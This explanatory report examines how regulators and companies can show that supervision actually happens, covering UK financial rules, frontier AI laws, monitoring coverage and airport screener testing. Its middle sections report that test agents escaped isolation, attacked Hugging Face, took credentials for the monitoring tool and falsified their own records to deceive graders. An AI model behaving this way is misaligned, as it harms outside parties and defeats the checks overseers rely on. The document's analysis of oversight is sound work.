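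In October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed reducing the regime's requirements. Compliance costs firms £434.5 million a year, and the FCA expects its proposals to cut this by about 53%, according to a summary by the law firm Katten, *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The proposals would end annual certification. Firms would still have to keep statements of responsibilities up to date but would no longer have to send revised versions to the regulators.

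Larger firms would notify the regulator of appointments to some roles, including head of internal audit, instead of seeking approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about this change. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) says the regulators recognise that a lighter burden may mean more risk.

Much of what would go is evidence about who holds a job and whether they are suitable, so losing it may do little damage to supervision. The duty of responsibility would stay. The regulators could use part of the roughly £230 million saved each year to find out what the remaining managers do. If checking one manager's reasonable steps in depth cost £20,000, checking a random sample of 500 would cost £10 million, less than 5% of one year's saving.

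### Senior managers and AI

British regulators intend to apply the same approach to AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice without creating new rules. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own areas and to take responsibility for its risks from the design stage. They must know enough to oversee the system and challenge the people running it, but need not understand every technical detail.

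The guidance also says boards should receive regular information that lets them monitor outcomes, which is a limited form of evidence. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants meaningful human oversight, not a "box-ticking exercise". It also reports that the FCA found some firms had no formal processes to test and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. However, the FCA does not appear to require senior managers to collect any particular figure, such as an override rate or the share of faults that reviewers catch.

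The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), produced with the FCA and published the same month, surveyed firms about their own arrangements. Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, so they do not describe the whole industry. Among those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

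The 2% includes only firms that say they have given agents broad autonomy, so it could leave out some firms whose employees approve everything an agent recommends.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents had firm-wide policies, principles or standards on AI. Firms were much more likely to report human approval and review before deployment than continued monitoring and periodic review afterwards. They appear to be better at designing controls than at making sure those controls work in practice. A senior manager who relied on the checks made before deployment would have little idea how a system was performing a year later.

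Naming someone does not guarantee that one person feels responsible. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) summarises a survey in which 84% of firms had an accountable person for their approach to AI, but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Each may assume that another is checking. A statement of responsibilities can reduce this risk if it specifies which system each manager answers for.

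Software bought from outside suppliers is even harder to supervise. For systems they built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For the third-party systems that mattered most to their business, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The Abarca case suggests that a supplier's assurances may not be enough if the system fails. A manager could ask for the right to use known faults to test the supplier's software.

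Officials have become more doubtful about the "human in the loop", the person who checks an AI system's outputs before they take effect. According to Mondaq, the FCA regards such checks as important but warns firms not to rely on them too much. If people often have to step in to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the system. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board think retaining overall accountability is more important.

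Firms have raised similar doubts. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that managing the risks would require more testing and monitoring, and limits on what AI systems may do. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member thought that errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor parts of a system in real time, not just its outputs. Knight's staff needed a faster way to disconnect SMARS, but consortium members worried that switching off a faulty system could interrupt payments across the financial system.

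These are good reasons not to depend on an employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day. But overall accountability is a weak replacement if it only means that a more senior person signs. The lender's senior manager cannot read the loan applications and knows only what others report about the reviewers. A safety officer at an AI company is in the same position. The lender's manager could require monthly figures on how often reviewers opened applicants' documents and how many planted faults they caught, and a list of what the firm changed as a result. If the FCA treated never asking for such figures as a failure to take reasonable steps, personal liability would give managers a strong reason to measure supervision.

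The FCA is also extending its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. This could reveal problems before they harm customers. But a firm can report a near-miss only if somebody notices it, so a lender whose reviewers never check the AI's output may have none to report.

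## Safety frameworks and oversight at frontier AI developers

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These models increasingly work as agents, and a company may launch tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests, far more than its staff could watch. Staff therefore rely on monitoring software that examines what the agents do and alerts someone when it finds a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible.

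### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier models, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Those duties are separate from the human oversight that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems.

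| | Documents | Named roles | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public safety framework, report on each new model, confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Company describes its internal governance | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours, or 24 hours | None required |
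| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office | Company assigns responsibility for risk at each level | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, it must include the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions, the precautions themselves and the company's internal governance, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The company must review the framework every year and may not lie about whether it complies. But an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company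 could therefore follow its framework while doing very little monitoring, if the framework promised no more than that.

Outsiders can easily check some of these documents by comparing a company's promises with what it has published, but this doesn't show whether its monitoring software ran on a given day. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The group had made a similar accusation in February, which OpenAI disputed, according to Fortune (2026).

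OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own safety leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee on its foundation's board. Both can ask how well monitoring works, but their existence shows only that OpenAI appointed supervisors, not whether oversight happened. None of the four sets of rules makes a named manager personally answerable to a regulator, whereas Britain's financial rules do.

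Incident reports come closer to showing that oversight happened, because a company can only report what it has noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four things, according to IRMI. The list doesn't include when the company discovered the incident or whether its monitoring was on at the time. A year without reports would prove little, because a company that wasn't monitoring might also have nothing to report.

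Illinois's annual audit is the only duty in the table that could show that monitoring was running on a given day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. The law also covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor could establish which agents the monitoring software had examined on 3 March from the software's logs, but not from reading the framework and interviewing staff.

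Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write themselves. The extent of that move will depend on what the auditors test. Because they audit compliance, a company whose framework sets no target for monitoring might pass while doing little monitoring. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers.

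### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says it was testing how well two models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet.

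KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face login details matching ones that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI concluded from this on 20 July that its agents were probably involved, and it told the public the next day.

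The tool's alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not their earlier attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack back to it. Hugging Face probably would have done so, because OpenAI's server name had appeared in its investigation. Hugging Face's records would then have been the only evidence that the supervision had failed, much as a school bus's cameras recorded what Waymo's assistant got wrong.

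OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, the security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the same kind of cybersecurity test but advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was.

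An auditor who asked about 27 June would therefore have found good evidence of supervision. The monitoring was running and raised an alert, and people investigated the right test. They apparently could have had the run stopped, but judged the risk too low to justify it. The July attack came from later runs, so stopping that run would not by itself have prevented it. Suspending all tests of this kind until staff understood the agents' behaviour might have. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

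It is doubtful whether any of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI calls the answer "far from clear" under all three laws. Future of Privacy Forum's list of reportable incidents includes a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, which seems to describe the attack. But New York's definition also requires the conduct to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

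### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between an event and the company learning of it. It measures supervision more directly than a framework can, because a company will usually find out late if its monitoring was off or its staff ignored the alerts.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Company learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
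| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | At least 44 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | At most about four months |

The last figure is an upper limit because Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and must have discovered them earlier. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

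Shorter reporting deadlines would do little about delays like these. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, California's 15-day period would have run from 20 July to 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. New York's 72-hour period would have cut those 24 days to 12. In the Medicare case, neither period could have started until at least 44 days after the event.

Known delays also give too favourable a picture because they leave out undiscovered incidents. If a company searches its old records and finds some of these, its average delay will rise even though its supervision has improved. OpenAI did such a review after July. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.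 A regulator that compared companies by average delay alone would penalise those that searched their records. It would do better to separate incidents caught by live monitoring from those found in later searches.

The delay has several stages, and companies can shorten each one separately. According to OpenAI's report, the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, some of which belonged to the security monitoring tool.

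OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. Teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, this would have led to a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the passwords but six days too late to help Hugging Face.

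Such a strict rule will be hard to keep if most alerts are false. Suppose monitoring software examines a million runs a day, ten of which contain a serious problem. If it catches nine of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, staff would receive about 1,000 false alerts for nine real ones, and pausing the activity each time they were unsure would halt research. They would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly, as the staff at Knight Capital overlooked 97 emails. An auditor should therefore ask how fast the teams responded, how many alerts they received, and how many they closed without an investigation.

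### Coverage

Delay depends heavily on how much a company monitors. OpenAI's main monitoring tool is another AI model that reads agents' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Before July, the company had used it mostly on agents that write code for its own staff and much less on research such as the Hugging Face test. OpenAI now says it is expanding this monitoring "with the goal of covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools".

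This is a sensible goal, because an agent that can run programs or reach a network can do far more damage than a model that only produces text. But OpenAI gives no figure for how much it covers now and no date for reaching the goal. To calculate one, it would need a complete list of its workloads, including those that a researcher starts without telling the security team. Coverage on a given day would then be

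hours of agent activity monitored ÷ total hours of agent activity.

If 1,200 agents run for 24 hours and the monitoring software fails for three of those hours, coverage is 25,200 of 28,800 agent-hours, or 87.5%. Even if a company monitors 99% of its activity, the remaining 1% may be the tests in which it has switched off the other safeguards, so it should report coverage of those tests separately.

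Even modest coverage would probably have included some of the agents in the July attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined in. If the total was 30,000, the chance that a random sample of 100 would contain at least one attacker is

1 − (1 − 700 ÷ 30,000)^100 ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

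The reviewer would still have had to recognise what the agent was doing. Many of the records run to millions of words or word fragments, so no person could have read 100 of them in time. Monitoring software could have, and OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack in detail and improving its methods for finding that kind of behaviour, so the system may do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour.

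Coverage figures are also reliable only if the records are accurate. Operators at a nuclear plant cannot easily rewrite the door computer's data, but OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their own actions to deceive the software that graded them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. These were all small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent deleting its records afterwards, though it could not rule this out. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its monitors, which may not be the records METR examined. Since the agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, an auditor would want to know whether OpenAI now stores its monitoring logs where no agent can reach them.

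### METR's investigation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the most thorough outside check so far. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents, including unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The three reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

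To check whether the records were complete, METR took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that the agents in its records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data.

METR could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. There was so much material that the team relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out that the agents had misled the team.

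The investigation's scope matters even more for judging OpenAI's supervision. METR and OpenAI agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did from 8 to 13 July, but not why OpenAI's staff failed to notice for a week. The warnings in May and June are public because OpenAI chose to describe them.

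OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also admits that it considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason for this concern because it would not need an invitation.

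A reader made this objection in a comment on METR's LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, calling the terms "extremely restrictive" and asking for the kind of access the NTSB has. In the Tempe case, the NTSB was able to examine how Uber supervised its operators. METR also wants more access than it got in July. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

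### Pledges, audits and subpoenas

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company continuously, might show how supervision works on an ordinary day, which investigations after an incident cannot. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who could open the monitoring logs for any date could establish whether the software was running and what staff did about its alerts, but one who could see only what the company selected would know little more than METR did. The terms should also specify who can end the arrangement, since a company that can dismiss its evaluators at will has considerable influence over them.

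METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* provides some precedent for looking inside companies before anything goes wrong. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed confidential evidence about how they control their agents. The companies decided which of that evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the report. These terms are better than those of the July investigation, though a company could still keep its worst figures private.

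On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. CBS News reports that it commits them to "robust internal controls", and the Associated Press reports that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it gives outsiders no right to see anything. If a company hired an auditor under the accord and let them test its monitoring, the result could be as informative as an Illinois audit and come more than a year earlier.

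California's bill AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a state registry before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. This could help a company or regulator avoid an incompetent auditor. But enrolment alone would not give an auditor access to a company's logs, and California does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

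California has obtained stronger access by other means. In September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into several cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

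No court has ruled on these allegations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, as the case against Cigna did, so this one may reveal how much of OpenAI's testing anyone was monitoring in July. It would do so long after the event, and only because the attack had already become public.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

Companies have good arguments for designing their own supervision. They understand their models much better than any government does, and the models change faster than legislators can amend a law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a compromise in which companies choose their methods and disclose the evidence behind them, and governments verify the companies' claims. Frontier developers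 also fit Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for letting firms manage their own risks, which supports letting these companies choose their methods.

Voluntary arrangements may also encourage candour. No law appears to have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack, yet it published a timeline accurate to the minute, including the warnings that its staff had misjudged. California sued less than three months later. Other companies may conclude that they should write shorter reports or avoid searching their old records.

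Regulators can reward candour and still require disclosure. A state could reduce penalties for incidents that a company discovers and reports promptly, as the American nuclear regulator does for false log entries.

Companies' expertise is also a weaker argument against requiring them to measure their oversight than against telling them how to carry it out. OpenAI knows better than California how to detect a misbehaving agent, but California does not need that knowledge to ask how many hours of agent activity went unmonitored last month. Companies would have to agree on how to count those hours. They might want to keep the raw figures from competitors, but they could report them confidentially, as they already must with their assessments of risk from internal use.

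The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes how OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 after July. The company now wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). This would extend the law to the stage at which the July attack happened and stop competitors from saving money by not monitoring their tests. But if the amendment required only that a company have a monitoring system, OpenAI could probably have complied on 27 June, when its security tool raised an alert and the test continued.

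## Testing airport X-ray screeners with planted threats

An airport X-ray screener may work for years without seeing a bomb, so one who clears every bag will almost always be right. The record of an ordinary shift will not distinguish that person from a careful colleague. Many airports therefore test screeners with software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it.

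This kind of test can prove that someone looked, which signatures and door records cannot. A screener who reports a planted gun has almost certainly examined the image, unless they report every bag.

### How threat image projection works

The technique is called threat image projection (TIP). Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

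1. The software selects a small share of bags, usually 1% to 4%, and projects a stored image of a prohibited item onto the X-ray image at a random position.
2. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if they suspect a threat.
3. The system immediately tells the screener whether it had planted an item.
4. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted item. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
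5. The software stores the result as a hit or a miss under the screener's login.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who misses the item also gets a message. Screeners know that the software monitors them, but they don't know which bags it will use to test them, so they cannot save their effort for the test, as hospital staff could when they saw the hand-hygiene auditors arrive.

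The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 work by Broadbent, which discussed how efficiently people monitor radar or inspect industrial goods.

Many countries now require threat image projection (TIP), according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Buser and colleagues say a national aviation security plan may include TIP alongside other measures, such as searching a set percentage of bags by hand. They also say the EU requires extra training for screeners whose TIP score falls below a threshold. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the images approved for use on aviation equipment.

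Federal law in the United States requires airport screeners to pass an annual proficiency review and generally requires those who fail an operational test to complete remedial training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs most US screeners, uses threat image projection (TIP) and requires airports to report the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that this reporting was incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. Some of the software was incompatible, and the machines could not upload results automatically. The TSA had not done a national analysis of the results it did receive, so it did not know how well its screeners across the country found planted threats.

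### Hits and false alarms

Airports usually grade screeners by their hit rate, the share of planted threats they report. A screener can reach a 100% hit rate without exercising any judgement by reporting every bag, but their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags they report, will also be 100%.

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose that Anna reports 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags, while Ben reports 95% of threats and 40% of harmless bags. Ben has the better hit rate, but he would have colleagues search 400 of every 1,000 harmless bags, compared with 50 for Anna. Psychologists separate the ability to tell threats from harmless bags from the mere willingness to raise an alarm, using a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

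d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. Anna's d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.9, and Ben's is 1.64 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.9. Someone who reports 99% of threats and 99% of harmless bags scores zero.

In cabin baggage, however, airports rarely know the false-alarm rate. Hofer and Schwaninger studied 333 cabin screeners, whose rate of alarms on bags without a planted item ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because a screener who finds a real knife produces the same entry as one who mistakes a hairbrush for a knife. Buser and colleagues add that many such alarms concern liquids or electronics that the passenger packed wrongly.

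False alarms can be measured in hold baggage screening. Its screeners often sit away from the passengers, so the software can show them an entire bag that does not exist. In Hofer and Schwaninger's second study, half of these fictional bags contained a bomb, and any alarm on the other half was false. The lender could do the same by planting recommendations it knows to be sound among the faulty ones. It could then identify reviewers who have a high hit rate only because they reject most recommendations, sound or faulty.

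### How many tests are enough

A few planted tests can expose a complete absence of review. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of faults, the chance of missing five planted ones in a row is

0.2^5 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%,

whereas a reviewer who approves everything will miss all five. Even among 100 careful reviewers, the chance that any of them would miss all five is only about 3%. The calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If all five faults involved the same type of forged payslip, a careful reviewer who had never learned to recognise that forgery might miss every one, so the tester should vary the faults.

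Partial neglect takes more tests to detect. A reviewer who reads only half the files, but reads those carefully, catches 40% of faults and has an 8% chance of missing five in a row. This reviewer will usually catch one or two of the five and so avoid suspicion. With 20 tests and a pass mark of 13, about 97% of careful reviewers would pass, but only 2% of those who read half the files.

Grading individual reviewers takes even more tests. A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 planted faults scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. An employer that requires a catch rate of 80% cannot be confident that this reviewer meets it.

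Hofer and Schwaninger tested whether real screeners' scores measure a stable skill by comparing each person's scores on odd and even days. If they do, people who do well on odd days should also do well on even days. For the 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 even with seven months of data. Correlations between successive months were at most 0.58, which they judged too low for assessing individuals. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

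The planted items in cabin baggage were probably too easy to detect. Nearly all screeners scored very high, so their scores differed little. Chance also affected scores more than in hold baggage, where each bomb stayed in a fixed position in a fixed bag. In cabin baggage, the software might place a gun in an almost empty bag for one screener and behind a laptop for another.

Buser and colleagues had far more data: 1,199,838 planted tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If one set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long should have a reliability of

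k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how a score's reliability rises with the number of tests. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, for example, 200 should give 1.4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well. As long as the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Specialists in testing recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener encountered 345 in six months.

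Reliability fell as the scores rose. By the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 tests per screener, more than anyone had taken. This is a problem for an airport that wants to rank its screeners or, as some do, reward and penalise them by score. It matters less to an inspector checking whether screeners look at the images at all. If nearly every screener finds most of the planted threats and rarely raises a false alarm, they are looking, even if it is unclear who is best.

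The lender could therefore learn something useful quite soon. If it planted faults in 2.9% of recommendations, the rate at the European airport, and each review took five minutes, a reviewer would encounter five planted faults in about two working days. Encountering 100 would take about seven weeks of full-time work.

### Rare threats are easier to miss

A planted test can also overstate how well screeners perform, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one laboratory experiment, volunteers looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. With realistic X-ray images of bags, the miss rate rose from 20% to 46% when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 2%. In *Exploring the boundaries of the low prevalence effect*, Rich, Kunar and colleagues found the effect even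 in searches that people can do efficiently.

Professional screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 new American screeners inspect several sets of bags. In the first three sets, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained one, and the screeners received full feedback. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to a fifth set in which threats were rare again.

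The finding counts against tests that pack many faults into a short session. If 10% of the recommendations in an experiment for the EU AI Act are faulty, compared with 0.5% in the lender's ordinary work, the lender's reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the faults in the experiment than they do in ordinary work. Planting faults at a low rate in the normal workflow is more realistic, though a rate of 2.9% is still nearly six times the lender's real rate.

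Because of the same effect, planting threats may improve supervision as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for the letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Most other remedies, such as forcing people to wait before answering or showing them which areas they had not yet looked at, have not removed the effect. Filming participants raised their overall detection rate but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

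Some of the evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and others tried to raise detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did so, and these also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. This comparison is demanding because a second screener costs far more than an occasional planted case, and it does not show how much planted cases help a clinic that can afford only one screener.

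### Covert tests with real objects

Airports also send people through security with real prohibited items. These covert tests show whether success with planted images carries over to physical objects. At the European airport, screeners at the X-ray machines found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% in TIP will find 90% of real threats.

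The result of a covert test depends heavily on its difficulty, which the airport graded at three levels. The study's estimates imply that a screener who passes 80% of the easiest tests would pass about 58% of those at the middle level and 32% of the hardest. A regulator who compared two airports' pass rates without knowing how well the testers had hidden the items could easily rank the airports in the wrong order.

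In the best-known American result, the TSA failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a 2015 internal test by the Department of Homeland Security, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. Even a small test can establish that a failure rate is high. If testers made only 20 attempts and 19 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 75% to nearly 100%. But the result does not show that screeners at X-ray monitors miss 95% of weapons, because the testers may have hidden items in ways that are difficult to detect, and covert tests can also involve body searches and searches of bags by hand.

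The TSA had its own covert testing programme, in which people the screeners were not supposed to recognise carried prohibited items through checkpoints. According to GAO, the TSA found in 2015 that one of its programmes had produced unreliable results in earlier years, with pass rates that were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check. A planted test is strong evidence only if the people running it have no reason to make it easy or to warn the staff. If the lender's own managers choose the faults, run the tests and report the scores, an inspector is again relying on the lender's word.

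### Objections to planted tests

Screeners may recognise a planted item because it looks artificial. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners at an international airport judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. The European airport had about 1,000 stored images for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Its average hit rate rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they had learned the images, and the data are not enough to tell which. The researchers recommend checking the images for visible flaws and replacing the easiest ones, particularly when the average hit rate approaches 90%. If TIP scores rise for several years while results on equally difficult covert tests stay flat, the screeners have probably learned to recognise the planted images.

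A second worry is that planting threats makes them more common, which changes the attention the test is supposed to measure. This is a serious problem for a one-off audit. If an auditor plants faults during one week a year, the lender's reviewers may be unusually alert that week, and the auditor will learn little about the other 51. The problem is much less serious when testing is continuous, because screeners then always expect a planted threat and look for real ones with the same attention that the test measures.

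Permanent testing may direct that attention unevenly, however. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted displays. At the European airport, more than 60% of the images in the library were of bombs. In the airport's covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun of similar difficulty. Screeners may have had too little practice with knives, but the mix of images cannot be the whole explanation, because guns were also a small part of the library and screeners found them about as often as bombs. Planting a varied set of items and reporting the results for each type would at least show which types screeners miss most often.

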